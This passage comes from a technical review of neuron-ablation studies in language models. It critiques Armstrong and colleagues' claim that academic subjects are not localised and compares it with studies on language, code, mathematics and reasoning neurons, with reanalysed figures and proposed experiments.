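Armstrong and colleagues' averages don't fit their description of the damage from ablating subject sets, which they call "flat" and, for sets of every size, "undifferentiated from random". Ablating the 2% sets lowered accuracy on the target group by 0.121 to 0.181 after subtracting the random control. They call these numbers "accuracy points", but the scale must run from 0 to 1, since they say that the ablations disrupted the models' general ability to answer questions. So ablating a subject's set lowered a model's accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others.

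According to the paper, the target lost at most 2.4 times as much as the other groups in any model. Even a ratio of 2.4 means the losses were uneven across groups, and the published ranges imply a higher ratio. One model lost an average of 0.031 on the other groups. Every model lost at least 0.121 on the target, so that model's ratio was at least 0.121/0.031 = 3.9. We calculated this ratio ourselves, and Armstrong and colleagues may have computed theirs differently.

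The difference between the two averages is more reliable than the ratio, and the random control cancels out of it. Based on the ranges, the difference was at least 4.5 percentage points in every model (0.121 − 0.076 = 0.045).

A rough estimate of the standard error helps judge whether this gap is more than noise. Each of the three MMLU groups has about 200 questions. Suppose that for 30% of them, switching from the group's own set to another group's set changes whether the model answers correctly. The standard error for one group is then about 3.9 points, and averaging over four groups roughly halves it. A gap of 4.5 points would be a little over two standard errors, and the actual gap may be larger.

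Ablating the elementary science set hurt all four groups. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the everyday English and common sense that elementary science questions share with the rest. They report that ablating each of the other three sets caused losses of similar size on its target and on the other groups. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, because if every set harmed its target and the other groups about equally, the two averages would be about equal too. At least one set must have clearly harmed its own subject more than the others, so the individual entries matter more here than any summary.

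These results are still very different from those for Chinese. The subject sets probably do modest selective damage on top of a more general loss. It is fair to call that "not localised", but "no effect beyond random" understates the damage.

### What an activation share of 0.60 leaves out

No neuron in any of the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject. In the model with the highest values, the 99th percentile was 0.388, which leaves 0.612 for the other three subject groups, or an average of 0.204 each. A neuron at that percentile is therefore 1.9 times as active on its top subject as on the average of the others (0.388/0.204). This is a real difference, but much smaller than the 4.5-fold difference at a share of 0.60.

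The threshold is also a poor guide to whether a set matters. The four language and code sets hardly overlap, so together they contain almost 8% of a model's neurons, while at most 1.14% of all neurons have a share above 0.60. By this calculation, more than 85% of the neurons in those sets also fall below the threshold, yet ablating the sets does severe damage. The few neurons above it may cause much of that damage, but the paper doesn't test them separately. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless argue that the elementary science set can't be specific to its subject because it contains no neuron above 0.60.

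A more basic problem is that the share uses a neuron's average activity over all tokens. Every token of a Chinese passage belongs to a Chinese text in an obvious way, so a neuron can be active on nearly all of them. A biology question consists mostly of ordinary English words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "mitochondria", which makes up one token in 200 of the biology texts, and 0.1 on every other token in every subject. Its average is about 0.15 on biology and 0.10 on each of the other three groups, so its share for biology is

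0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.33

A neuron could respond a hundred times more strongly to a biological term than to anything else and still be far below 0.60. The absence of highly selective neurons for subjects could therefore reflect how rarely subject-specific words occur. A simple check would be to measure activity only on the most informative words in each question.

### Why the sets hardly overlap

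Armstrong and colleagues present the small overlap between the language sets as a trace of how training divided the model's neurons. They don't compare it with the overlap expected by chance, but we can. If two sets each contain a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the neurons, they share a fraction ρ² and together cover 2ρ − ρ². The expected Jaccard index is

ρ² / (2ρ − ρ²) = ρ / (2 − ρ) = 0.02 / 1.98 ≈ 0.010

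The largest overlap between two language or code sets was 0.0029, less than a third of the overlap expected by chance. But the ranking rule pushes the overlap below chance for any set of domains, because a neuron's shares add up to one. A high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese, so few neurons can rank near the top for both.

The subject sets confirm that this method produces nearly disjoint sets with or without localisation. For five of the six pairs of subjects, the overlap was at most 0.0015 in every model, which is lower than the overlap between the Spanish and Chinese sets in Mistral.

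The sixth pair, biomedical subjects and elementary science, had overlaps of 0.0115 to 0.0162, slightly above chance. At the upper end, about 3% of the neurons in each set also belong to the other. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the above-chance overlap to the biology questions in both groups. That seems plausible, and it is a small sign that the subject sets respond to content.

### Subjects and languages faced different tests

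The conclusion depends on comparing subjects with languages, but Armstrong and colleagues changed more than the kind of domain between the two experiments. Most importantly, they measured damage by accuracy for the subjects and by negative log-likelihood, which is more sensitive, for the languages and code. They could have reported a finer measure for the subjects too, because they scored the questions by comparing the log-probabilities of the answer letters.

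The two measures also test different abilities. To predict Chinese text, a model has to choose Chinese characters, follow Chinese grammar and sometimes recall a fact. A multiple-choice biology question mainly tests whether the model recalls a fact, and the model's English grammar isn't scored. Losing the neurons that handle a language's characters and grammar, which have no equivalent in biology, can severely worsen a model's result on the first measure.

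The texts used to select neurons also matched the test more closely for languages than for subjects. For languages, Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons and measured damage on the same kind of running text. For subjects, they selected neurons on questions without answer options, to avoid clustering by answer letter, and then tested the model on multiple-choice answers. Neurons that help the model compare options or recall a fact at the end of the prompt may not have been very active when it read the question alone.

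Like elementary science, English and code each come from a dataset that no other domain uses, so the choice of dataset could explain why they separate from the other domains. Spanish and Chinese share a dataset, so that choice can't explain the separation between them.

Having only one random control matters less than these differences. It could shift the loss for each subject by a few points, but a language loss of several nats is far too large for an ordinary random set to explain. Excluding the most active neurons from the random set also makes it less likely that the control includes a neuron that the whole model depends on.

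A fairer comparison would measure the loss per token on textbook passages in biology, law and mathematics, and on the same passages translated into Spanish and Chinese. The researchers could then select neurons by subject or by language from one collection of texts and measure both sets with the same score. The languages would probably still stand out, but the gap could change a lot.

### Code neurons and mathematics

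Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the language and code sets matter for mathematics. They gave each model the same 150 GSM8K problems and let it write up to 256 tokens per answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Ablated set | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
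| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Scores were 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points lower with the code set ablated than under the random control. With 150 problems, each difference has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain losses this large in all three models. The exact sizes of the losses are less certain. Armstrong and colleagues call the Qwen results conservative, but Qwen's high score under the random control inflates its net loss. Compared with the intact model, ablating the code set lowered Qwen's score by only 12.0 points.

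Their experiment can't separate reasoning from notation, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. They selected the code neurons by comparing Python with ordinary prose in three languages. Python and written solutions to mathematics problems both contain far more digits, operators and equals signs than ordinary prose. If the set includes neurons that help the model write "12 × 4 = 48", ablating it would lower the GSM8K score even if the model could still work out which numbers to multiply. Problems that require a verbal answer, or arithmetic with the numbers spelled out, would help distinguish reasoning from notation.

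The result also weakens the claim of selective damage. In the damage matrix, ablating the code set appears to harm only code because the other columns are English, Spanish and Chinese. A mathematics column would show a large loss in the same row. Whether damage looks selective always depends on which domains researchers test, and this matrix covers only four.

The results for the other sets are less clear. Ablating the Chinese set lowered Llama's score by 10.0 points relative to the random control, but changed the scores of Qwen and Mistral by little more than a point. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama learned more of its mathematics from Chinese text. They base this on presumed differences in training data, and a loss of about two standard errors in one model is weak evidence for it. Ablating the English set also lowered Llama's score, by 13.3 points, and hardly affected the other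 two models, even though every problem was in English.

### Knowledge of Chinese or the ability to write it?

In all three models, the neurons in the Spanish and Chinese sets were concentrated in the last layers, while those for English and code were spread more evenly. The last layers finalize the model's prediction of the next token. The Chinese-set neurons there could hold facts the model learned from Chinese texts, or they could just help turn a finished answer into Chinese characters.

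The size of the loss in Mistral suggests that the ablation damaged the model's ability to write Chinese. The loss of 8.58 nats is an average over all tokens, including punctuation and common words. If only one token in ten depended on factual knowledge and the ablation affected no others, those tokens would have to lose about 86 nats each on average. It is far more likely that the ablation made Chinese characters in general improbable. Srivastav's experiment on Qwen 3.5-2B fits this reading, since deleting a language direction stopped the model from writing Chinese only when he deleted it at the last layer.

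Armstrong and colleagues didn't test what knowledge the model retained after the ablation. A test could ask exam questions in Chinese and score only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the model would have to process Chinese but not write it. Another test could ask in English about facts that mostly appear in Chinese sources. If the model still answered correctly, the ablated neurons would be necessary for writing Chinese but not for recalling what it learned in training.

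Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the exam version. They ranked neurons in newer models by the size of their contributions and zeroed the top 10% in every layer. They identified one set of neurons using Chinese text-generation tasks and another using Chinese multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models on two Chinese exam benchmarks with four options per question.

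Removing the text-generation set lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on the C-Eval exam from 84.4% to 76.8%, while removing the multiple-choice set lowered it to 37.4%. Removing 10% of the neurons at random left accuracy at about 83%. Results for Qwen3.6 were similar. In GLM-4.7-Flash, removing the multiple-choice set also caused the larger drop, but removing the text-generation set lowered accuracy more than it did in the Qwen models. So in at least two models, the neurons that contribute most to Chinese text generation are not the ones that hold most of what the exam requires.

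This doesn't settle the question for Mistral. In three other models, ablating either Chinese set lowered exam accuracy to between 24% and 30%, close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues also left neurons in a set when other domains used them too, so some of these losses may be unrelated to Chinese. Part of the extra damage from ablating the multiple-choice set may also come from the answer format. Still, their results show that ablating a set found with running text can leave most exam knowledge intact, so damage to Chinese text is a doubtful measure of where a model stores its facts.

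### How concentrated the language sets are

Armstrong and colleagues report two figures for how much of the damage comes from 2% of the neurons. In their list of contributions, a 2% set accounts for about 94% of the largest loss they observed at any set size, but in their results the average is 72%.

The lower figure is more plausible. They report that the curves for Spanish and Chinese rise fastest as the sets of ablated neurons grow, and that the curve for English is the shallowest in every model. Chinese in Mistral, their clearest case, lost 6.09 nats with 0.5% of the neurons ablated and 8.58 nats with 2%. The loss at 2% is 91.6% of the loss at 20%. An average of 94% would require the other domains to be more concentrated than Chinese, which has one of the fastest-rising curves. They take the shallow English curve as a sign that the model's English is spread throughout the network, so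 the result varies even among human languages.

The few neurons that matter for a language are also mixed in with all the others rather than grouped in one part of the model's weights. Armstrong and colleagues divided the neurons into blocks of 128 neighbours, hoping to save memory by storing blocks without domain-selective neurons at lower precision, but every block contained at least one domain-selective neuron.

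The paper also treats the three models as a scale series, because the average loss on the target rose from 1.82 nats in the smallest to 3.37 in the largest. But the models come from three companies, were trained on different data, and split text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token. Three numbers in random order would also increase from first to last one time in six. Chinese alone accounts for most of the increase. The four target losses in Mistral add up to 13.48 nats, of which Chinese contributes 8.58. The other three average 1.63, which is below the four-domain average in the much smaller Qwen model. A proper test of scale would compare several sizes of one model family trained on the same data.

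### Limits and related tests

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models, to base models (which haven't been trained to follow instructions) or to other architectures. They note that narrower subjects than their four broad groups might show more structure, and that choosing neurons by activity may miss some that matter. Alibaba, Meta and Mistral AI released the three models in 2024, and all are small by current standards. The paper is a preprint that still has a few placeholder references, and its code is not yet public, so other researchers can't easily resolve the conflicting figures.

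No one appears to have published a replication or reply. The closest contrasting evidence comes from methods that choose neurons by their effect on the answer. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, which appeared two months earlier, tested seven models on three legal benchmarks, medical exam questions, GSM8K, physical common sense and translation. For each task, it zeroed the 0.5% of neurons with the highest attribution scores.

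In four of the models, ablating one task's neurons often ruined performance on most of the other tasks too. The researchers then left out the neurons that appeared in the sets for all seven tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, these made up 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons selected for each task. They report that ablation then harmed mainly the task the neurons were selected for, in all seven models. If that is right, law and medicine have neurons that Armstrong and colleagues' activation shares would not reveal.

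The scores give reason for caution, though. Before the researchers removed the shared neurons, ablation reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the common-sense test from 78.8% to zero. That test has two options per question, so a model without the relevant knowledge could still get half right by guessing. A score of zero therefore suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Some of the starting scores are odd too. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 5.0% of the medical questions correctly when intact and 23.0% after the researchers zeroed random neurons, so the scoring may have depended heavily on the form of the answer.

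Han and colleagues also found strong selective damage with attribution scores, but for kinds of reasoning rather than academic subjects. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on those tasks and by 0.46 points on the others. Whether subjects look localised may therefore depend as much on how researchers choose the neurons as on the subjects. Running both selection methods on Armstrong and colleagues' three models, with the same questions and score, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

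## Which studies do find localised domains?

Several research groups have found small sets of neurons that matter much more for one domain than for others. The clearest results are for kinds of reasoning, human languages, code and mathematics. The evidence is much weaker for bodies of fact, such as medicine.

### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues tested whether large language models divide this work among their neurons in a similar way. They assembled 46 short tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on social reasoning and 9 on physical reasoning. One social task is about how Ali feels after winning a competition, and one physical task is about whether a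 rubber duck floats.

These domains differ from academic subjects because none of their tasks tests a body of specialist facts. A model can work out 132 − 129, but it can answer a question about mitochondria only if it has learned the relevant fact. Some of the tasks do depend on everyday knowledge, such as the fact that an iron chain sinks.

The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They then ablated the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. For example, they could ablate the subtraction neurons and test the model on syllogisms, which belong to the same domain, or on inferring emotions, which does not. A drop in performance on syllogisms would show that the neurons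 do more than help with the questions used to select them.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Formal reasoning dominates the same-domain average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers that average to 19.1 points.

The replacement value matters even more. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on a paired input with a different answer. If some neurons carry the first number in "132 − 129", giving them their values from "130 − 129" pushes the model towards the answer 1 instead of 3. This can do more damage than removing the information. When they repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with the activations set to zero, the losses were much smaller.

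| Domain of the ablated neurons | Six models, paired values: same domain | Six models, paired values: other domains | Qwen2.5-32B, zero: same domain | Qwen2.5-32B, zero: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

All figures are losses in percentage points. The damage was selective in every row, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant across the six models (p = 0.074). The neurons help with their own domain in particular, but zeroing them left most of each ability intact.

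Ablating more neurons did more damage, but the damage was less selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, with paired values and equal weight for each domain, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons caused a loss of 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points elsewhere. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio between them fell from 9.0 to 2.6.

Han and colleagues compared each domain's neurons with equally large sets for the other domains, but did not include a random control. Comparing domains with each other is a demanding test of selective damage, because the other sets also contain important neurons. However, it does not show how much of the damage to other domains a random set of neurons would have caused.

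### Could shared wording explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so they might share neurons for that reason alone. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks by how many neurons they shared, then compared the groups with the four intended domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the neuron-based grouping scored 0.78. Grouping the tasks by word counts scored 0.12, and grouping them by the meaning of their sentences, as measured by a separate language model, scored 0.39.

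The study also used a regression to predict how many neurons two tasks shared. Tasks in the same domain still tended to share more neurons after controlling for the similarity of their prompts. The coefficient for being in the same domain was 0.38 with the word-count control but only 0.14 with the sentence-meaning control, so similar meaning probably accounts for part of the sharing.

Another check used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model got both inputs of a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the division between kinds of reasoning depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and does not come from the prompts themselves.

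This is good evidence against the simplest objection, but it doesn't rule out that tasks in a domain share neurons because they share a format. GPT-2 mostly favoured the same answer for both inputs in a pair, so attribution patching had little change in behaviour to trace. A model that gives the right answers also needs neurons for producing them in the required form, which is often the same across a domain's tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two worked examples and a choice between two outcomes such as "floats" and "sinks", and this may account for some of the neurons they share. Three social tasks use a similar template, which may help explain why the physical neurons did the most damage outside their own domain.

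Han and colleagues also looked at free text, where the template matters less. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing the top 5% of language neurons produced ungrammatical text with the right physics, while zeroing the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons produced grammatical text with the wrong physics. These results show the pattern of a double dissociation, but they come from a single question, and the neuron sets were 50 times larger than in the main experiment.

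### Code, mathematics and medicine in mixture-of-experts models

Zhou and colleagues studied six mixture-of-experts models with about 7 to 35 billion parameters. These models send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, or experts. For each of five domains (general chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code), the researchers ranked neurons by the size of their contributions to the running vector. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain, compared with 15–24% between different domains. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

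Some of this overlap could arise because the model sends all mathematics texts to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated how much two samples would overlap if the same number of neurons were drawn at random from each expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 points higher, so the samples also shared more of the important neurons within each expert than chance would produce.

These patterns appear early in training. In OLMoE, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was already about 50 points after 20 billion tokens, and it stayed between 48 and 52 points for the rest of training. The model kept separate sets of neurons for its domains but replaced many of the neurons in them. The neuron rankings at the first and last pre-training checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34.

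To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10% for one domain in every layer. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to between 0% and 0.4% in all six models. Before the removal, Qwen3.5 had solved 98.2% of the problems in HumanEval, one of the two tests. Removing the mathematics neurons reduced scores to at most 1.1% on GSM8K and at most 7.6% on MATH-500, a harder test. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 15.86 points on any test. The selected neurons are therefore necessary for code and mathematics in these models.

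The ablation results do not show whether the damage is selective, because Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. The model without code neurons might also have failed at mathematics, medicine and Chinese. Many of the removed neurons probably serve several domains. In the 6.25% sets, 60% to 72% of a group's neurons also belonged to at least one other group's set, though the other group was sometimes the same domain in a different format.

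An ablation can also reduce a programming score to near zero without damaging programming specifically. Suppose a solution takes 300 tokens and the ablation gives each token a 1% chance of going irreparably wrong. The model will then finish only about 5% of its solutions (0.99³⁰⁰). When Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25% of the neurons in Qwen3, its scores on both programming tests and MATH-500 fell to at most 0.6%. They have already made the ablated models, so completing the damage matrix by testing each one on every domain would take relatively little effort.

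Of the domains tested, medicine is the closest to an academic subject, and its results are the least clear. The test was PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. In five models, removing either set of medical neurons (one selected using multiple-choice questions, the other using text-generation tasks) lowered the score by 4.8 to 38.0 points.

In Qwen1.5, removing neurons raised the score by changing the model's most common answer, without making it any better at medicine. The intact model answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions and scored 14.6%. After Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons selected from text-generation tasks, it answered "no" to 481 questions and scored 35.4%. Removing the multiple-choice set raised the score to 46.4%, with mostly "yes" and "no" answers.

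The same problem makes the losses in other models hard to interpret. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, more than intact GLM-4.7-Flash scored (53.4%). Always answering "no" would score 33.8%, close to the 36.0% that Qwen3 scored after losing one of its medical sets. So a large drop on PubMedQA could mean that the model lost medical knowledge or that it started to favour a less common answer. A test with balanced answers, or one that scores the probability of the correct answer for each question, would be more informative.

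### Neurons for human languages

Research on language-specific neurons is older and includes tests on several languages after each ablation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the activation entropy method (LAPE). They worked mainly with LLaMA-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and the multilingual model BLOOM. They took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy across languages and kept those active on about half or more of the tokens in at least one language.

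Zeroing a language's neurons mainly worsened the model's predictions of text in that language. To test longer answers, Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade LLaMA-2 70B's responses from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese responses from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

Removing one language's neurons often worsened answers in related languages too. The grade for French answers was 4.22 after the random ablation, 2.50 after removal of the French neurons and 2.57 after removal of the Spanish neurons. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and removing either language's set also lowered the grade for the other. The neurons seem to serve groups of related languages as well as individual ones.

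In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the model, in simplified Chinese characters, to describe the feelings of a climber on the summit of Mount Everest. Without the Chinese neurons, it replied in a mixture of English and traditional characters, but it still described the climber's excitement. It had apparently understood the question but lost much of its ability to write in the right script. The neurons' location supports this reading, since most of them were in the first few layers, which process the incoming words, or the last few, which produce the outgoing ones.

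*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and describes the method as highly dependent on the chosen thresholds.

Le and Li dispute the assumption behind LAPE in *CRANE*, arguing that a neuron can be active on a language without the model needing it. Their method starts with the score of the model's output and distributes it backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant. The amount that reaches a neuron is its relevance, R, for that text. They then calculate

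kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the neuron's average relevance over many texts in one language and σ is the standard deviation. A high value means that the neuron has unusually large relevance on a few texts. Le and Li select neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

They zeroed the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each random set had as many neurons as the set for the language in brackets.

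| Ablated set | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | Not given | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random (English) | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
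| Random (Chinese) | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random (Vietnamese) | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

The LAPE sets had almost no effect, even on their own languages, so the model did not need those neurons for these tests. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' results, because the model only had to choose an answer letter, not write Chinese or Vietnamese. The LAPE sets usually did less damage than random ones, possibly because random sets include neurons that the model uses in every language.

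CRANE's results are mixed. Removing its Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, to below the 25% expected from guessing. It also lowered the English score by 10.6 points and the Chinese score by 6.5, so the damage was selective but extended well beyond Vietnamese. Removing the English set lowered the English score by 11.0 points and the Vietnamese score by 9.1. Because the intact model scored 20.8 points above chance in English but only 12.2 above it in Vietnamese, removing the English set eliminated a larger share of the above-chance score in Vietnamese than in English.

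Removing the Chinese set lowered performance in Chinese by 1.6 points, while removing the matching random set lowered it by 3.0. Le and Li state that their sets beat random ones in every language, but their table contradicts this for Chinese. Their summary measure, which is higher when the loss is large in the target language and small elsewhere, was 0.078 for the Chinese set and 0.153 for the random set.

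One possible reason is that kurtosis does not depend on the size of a neuron's relevance values. Dividing them all by 1,000 would leave the kurtosis unchanged, so a neuron that barely affects the output can still rank near the top. Activation share has a similar weakness, described in an earlier section. Le and Li are right that a neuron can be active without being necessary, but their method does not reliably identify the necessary neurons either.

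### Hallucination neurons and co-active modules

Other work finds differences between domains without showing that the model needs the neurons involved. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) studies neurons whose activity predicts whether a model will answer incorrectly. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict this on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate classifier for each of six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains.

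The neurons help predict when an answer may be wrong, but setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers within a domain by only 0.2 percentage points, no more than chance could explain.

The failure to transfer may also be weak evidence about domains, because each domain came from a single dataset with its own kind of question. For instance, the financial questions were about the sentiment of a sentence, while the code questions were about whether a program had a security flaw. Transfer was best between law and science, with average AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science involve similar reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these were the only two domains in which the model chose from several written-out answers.

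*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) starts without domain labels. Its algorithm, IterD, divides the neurons of Qwen2.5 models into groups that tend to be active together while keeping the groups distinct. Researchers set the number of groups, using values such as 15 and 20. Co-activation is correlational evidence. It can suggest which neurons to ablate together, but two neurons can be active on the same texts even if the model needs only one of them, or neither.

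### The studies compared

The table includes the two experiments by Armstrong and colleagues from the previous section. A dash means that the column does not apply to evidence from co-activation.

| Study | Meaning of "domain" | Model size | How neurons were chosen | Replacement value | Random control | Other domains tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Language and kinds of reasoning | 24B–123B | Attribution patching, top 0.1% | Paired input; also mean and zero | No, other domains' sets | Yes | Loss of 25.9 points within a domain, 2.5 across |
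| Zhou and colleagues | Chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese, code | 7B–35B | Size of contribution, top 10% | Zero | Yes | No | Code and mathematics near zero; medicine uneven |
| Tang and colleagues | Human language | Mainly 7B–70B | Activation entropy, lowest 1% | Zero | Yes | Yes | Mostly selective, with spillover to related languages |
| *CRANE* | Human language | 7B | Kurtosis of relevance | Zero | Yes | Yes | Selective for Vietnamese, barely for English, not for Chinese |
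| Vaddi and Vaddi | Six datasets, from law to code | 3B–8B | Sparse classifier, under 0.1% | Zero and rescaled values | Yes | Yes | Predicts errors within a domain; ablation has no clear effect |
| *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* | Groups found without labels | Qwen2.5 family | Co-activation | – | – | – | Distinct groups of co-active neurons |
| Armstrong and colleagues, subjects | Groups of academic subjects | 1.5B–7B | Activation share, top 2% | Zero | One set | Yes | Loss of 12–18 points on the target, 3–8 elsewhere |
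| Armstrong and colleagues, languages and code | Human language or code | 1.5B–7B | Activation share, top 2% | Zero | One set | Yes | Loss of 1.8–3.4 nats on the target, almost none elsewhere |

### Why the results for subjects could differ

Han and colleagues' results conflict less with Armstrong and colleagues' weak result for academic subjects than it appears from the headline figures. When Han and colleagues set activations to zero, as Armstrong and colleagues did, physical reasoning lost 3.7 points and social reasoning 1.5, compared with 0.6 in other domains. The loss in social reasoning was therefore 2.5 times the loss in other domains, close to the highest ratio Armstrong and colleagues report for subjects, 2.4. The ratios for physical reasoning (6.2), formal reasoning (8.9) and language (12.1) were much higher, though the losses were at most 8.5 points.

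The size of the ablated set may account for some of the remaining difference. With paired values, Han and colleagues' ratio fell from 9.0 for the top 0.1% of neurons to 4.7 for the top 1% and 2.6 for the top 5%. Armstrong and colleagues used 2% in their main experiment. They also tried 0.5% and report no selective damage to subjects at that size, so set size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

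The method of selecting neurons matters. *CRANE* provides the most direct evidence, because it compares two methods on the same model and tests. Removing the Vietnamese neurons that LAPE selected did not lower the Vietnamese score, while removing those selected by relevance lowered it by 14.9 points. So even if activation share gives a weak result, attribution patching might still find neurons for biology or law. The study of legal reasoning in the previous section gives some support for this, despite the problems with its scores.

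Model size is harder to assess. Han and colleagues' smallest successful model was more than three times as large as Armstrong and colleagues' largest. But the damage within domains did not tend to increase with size between 24 and 123 billion parameters, with a loss of 23.5 points in the smallest of the six models and 23.1 in the largest. Any effect of size would have to appear mostly below 24 billion parameters, where Han and colleagues tested only GPT-2.

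Finally, a kind of reasoning may be easier to localise than a body of facts, because two subtraction problems require much the same procedure while two biology questions may require unrelated facts. Zhou and colleagues' weaker results for medicine fit this idea, but their tests used long solutions in code and mathematics and one-word answers in medicine, which could also explain the difference.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Armstrong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Han and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. Researchers could select neurons in both models by activation share and by attribution patching, once for academic subjects and once for Han and colleagues' kinds of reasoning. They would zero equal-sized sets of these neurons, do the same with many random sets matched by layer, and compare the probability of the correct answer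 in every domain.

Attribution patching would need pairs of biology questions with different answers, such as "The part of a cell that produces most of its energy is the" and "The part of a cell that contains most of its DNA is the". Researchers should also select neurons using questions on one branch of biology, such as virology, and test them on another, such as anatomy. Han and colleagues' design has this strength. Without it, a "biology set" could consist of neurons for the particular facts in the selection questions.

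If the selection method explains the conflict, attribution patching should show selective damage for subjects even in the small model. If model size explains it, subjects should be more localised in the larger model under the same method. If facts are organised differently from reasoning, subjects should be weakly localised in both models under both methods, while formal reasoning should be more localised than subjects in at least the larger model.

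## Why would a domain be readable but not localised?

If academic subjects are easy to decode but only weakly localised, several explanations are possible, and more than one may hold in the same model. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who changed how a model learns and then checked whether subjects separated inside it.

### The label arrives with the words

A question that mentions enzymes differs from one that mentions plaintiffs even before the first layer, and the layers only add to the running vectors. Let d(0) be the difference between the average pooled vectors of biology and law texts before the first layer, and u(k) the average difference in what layer k adds. After layer l the difference is

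d(l) = d(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(l)

The label becomes unreadable to linear probes only if the later terms cancel d(0) exactly. Belrose and colleagues' theorem shows that if any difference between the averages remains, some linear probe beats a constant guess. Later layers can make the label harder to read by adding other variation, but it takes up so few directions that they have plenty of others to write to.

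A probe can read a domain label that does not depend on any feed-forward neurons. If we zeroed all of these neurons, the model would lose most of its knowledge, but the word vectors would still be in the residual stream and a probe could still identify the subject. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, deliberately built such a label. They gave small models the same kind of text in several artificial forms and let each model learn one extra vector per form, which they added to every token. A probe could identify the form from that vector even if all later layers treated the forms alike.

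Voita and Titov's probes kept most of their accuracy when random layers replaced the trained ones, which fits this explanation. But the explanation must be incomplete. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found that the differences between domains grew in the later layers, so the layers must be adding something that varies with the domain.

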